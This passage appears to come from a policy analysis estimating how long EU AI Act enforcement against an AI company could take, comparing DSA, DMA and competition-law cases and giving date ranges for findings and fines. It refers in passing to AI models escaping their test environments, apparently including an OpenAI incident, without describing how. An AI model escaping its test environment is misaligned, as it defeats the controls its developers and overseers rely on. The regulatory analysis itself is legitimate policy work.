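The code of practice encourages the Office to talk first. A signatory can point to its commitments, offer to improve them and ask for another meeting. The law firm Loyens & Loeff similarly concludes from the DSA that early dialogue may help platforms avoid sanctions. If AI companies take the same approach, the Office might spend many months in talks before it opens a case, and those months would not count towards the case's duration.

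It is also uncertain whether the Commission has the political will to enforce the rules. Voss belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, but he has said that enforcement of the AI Act is "not on the level" he would like. Uuk summarises a New York Times report that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical harm it could cause. That hesitation would not necessarily affect any given case, but it makes legally risky cases less attractive to the Commission.

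### What other EU cases suggest

Three DSA fines are a small sample, so it helps to look at how long the Commission takes under related laws. The table shows when an AI case opened on 15 December 2026 would end if it took as long as each case listed.

| Fine | Law | Opening to fine | AI Act fine at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, April 2025 | DMA | 13 months | January 2028 |
| Google Search and Google Play, July 2026 | DMA | 28 months | April 2029 |
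| Google Android, July 2018 | Competition law | 39 months | March 2030 |
| Google advertising technology, September 2025 | Competition law | 50 months | February 2031 |

The DMA is the more useful comparison because it is recent and regulates large technology companies in advance. It also gives the Commission a 12-month target for a decision. The Commission nearly met this target for Apple and Meta but took more than twice as long for Google, although it opened all these cases on the same day in March 2024. *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) notes that Google had received preliminary findings by 2025. A soft deadline like this in the AI Act would therefore probably have helped only somewhat.

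Google spent part of the extra time negotiating. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it proposed changes that the Commission considered insufficient, and in May 2026 regulators gave it more time to modify its practices. An AI laboratory could prolong a case in the same way if it kept offering better safeguards.

The DMA's duties are also more specific than those in Article 55. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes a ban on ranking a company's own services above those of others. Proving that Google did this can be difficult, but the law states what Google must not do. The 13 months for Apple and Meta are best treated as the fastest plausible time for an AI case, not a typical one.

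Competition cases are slower partly because the Commission has to define a market, establish that the company dominates it and analyse the effects of its conduct. An AI Act case needs none of this, so the durations of 39 and 50 months probably overstate how long one would take. The competition cases are a better guide to how long appeals could last. The Court of Justice confirmed a fine of €4.125 billion in the Android case on 2 July 2026, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). This was almost eight years after the Commission's decision and more than 11 years after it had opened the case. A fine on OpenAI in December 2028 could remain in dispute well into the 2030s if the company appealed twice.

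### Time to a fine and time to changed conduct

People who worry about escaping models mostly want a company to change what it does next, which can happen years before or after the company is fined for what it did.

TikTok suspended its Lite rewards programme two days after the Commission opened the case, and made the withdrawal binding on day 105. An AI case opened on 15 December 2026 would reach day 105 at the end of March 2027, before METR's measure had doubled once. LinkedIn changed its advertising 85 days after the Commission sent it questions, without the Commission opening a case. Google also changed its search results before its DMA fine. It told Reuters that the changes were the "biggest downgrade in the product's history", although the Commission considered its plan insufficient.

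In other cases the change came after the fine. The Commission accepted X's action plan 222 days after fining the company, and Temu's 151 days after its fine.

TikTok Lite was also a clear exception. The next DSA case to produce a formal result was AliExpress's, with commitments on day 461. TikTok had little to lose by conceding. An AI laboratory might agree just as quickly to stronger test environments, since an escape is embarrassing and the fix is fairly cheap. It would have much more reason to resist a Commission request to delay a model that competitors could match within weeks.

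The DMA offers another way to decide what a company must do separately from whether to punish it. In "specification proceedings", the European Commission spells out how a company must carry out a duty, without assessing whether it broke the law or imposing a fine. The Commission opened two of these on Google in January 2026, one on how Android should work with AI services. The law gives it six months to finish, and it completed its first two such proceedings, which concerned Apple, in exactly that time. The AI Act has no such procedure, but the Commission could do something similar by requesting specific safeguards under Article 93 and deciding later whether to impose a fine.

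Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether enforcement caused a change. If OpenAI rebuilt its test environment in August 2026, it might have done so because of the Commission, the lawsuit in California or the shock of what had happened. A count of fines and binding commitments would not include the change.

### A reasonable range

The ranges below are judgements based on a small number of cases. They assume that the Commission opens a case in mid-December 2026.

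| Event | Time after opening | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First binding or publicly confirmed change in conduct | 3 to 15 months | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Preliminary findings | 9 to 18 months | September 2027 to June 2028 |
| Fine, if there is one | 18 to 36 months | June 2028 to December 2029 |

The first range runs from TikTok Lite's settlement to AliExpress's commitments, the two fastest formal results under the DSA. The range for a fine starts near Temu's 574 days and extends beyond AliExpress's 858 days, because the legal questions are newer and there are few technical staff. The chance of a fine by the end of 2028 is perhaps one in five, slightly below the DSA's track record, because the research exemption could defeat the case.

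Several developments would justify an earlier estimate:

- The Commission bases the case on something narrow, such as a false answer to a request for information. It could then avoid most of the dispute about what counts as adequate testing.
- It announces a model evaluation or a request for specific safeguards in the first half of 2027.
- It issues preliminary findings by October 2027, which would match the pace of its cases against Temu and the pornography platforms.

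Others would justify a later one:

- The Commission has not opened a case by the end of January 2027.
- A company asks the General Court to annul a demand for access to an unreleased model. The court would not have to suspend the case, but the Commission might prefer to wait for its reading of the exemption.
- The United States ties a tariff explicitly to the AI Act, or the Commission leaves many of the 40 new posts empty.
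- There are still no preliminary findings in March 2028, by which time the case would have passed the DSA's median of 451 days.

If another model escaped, this time causing serious damage in Europe, the Commission would probably request safeguards quickly but would not necessarily issue a fine quickly. It also opened its TikTok election case quickly but still has not issued findings.
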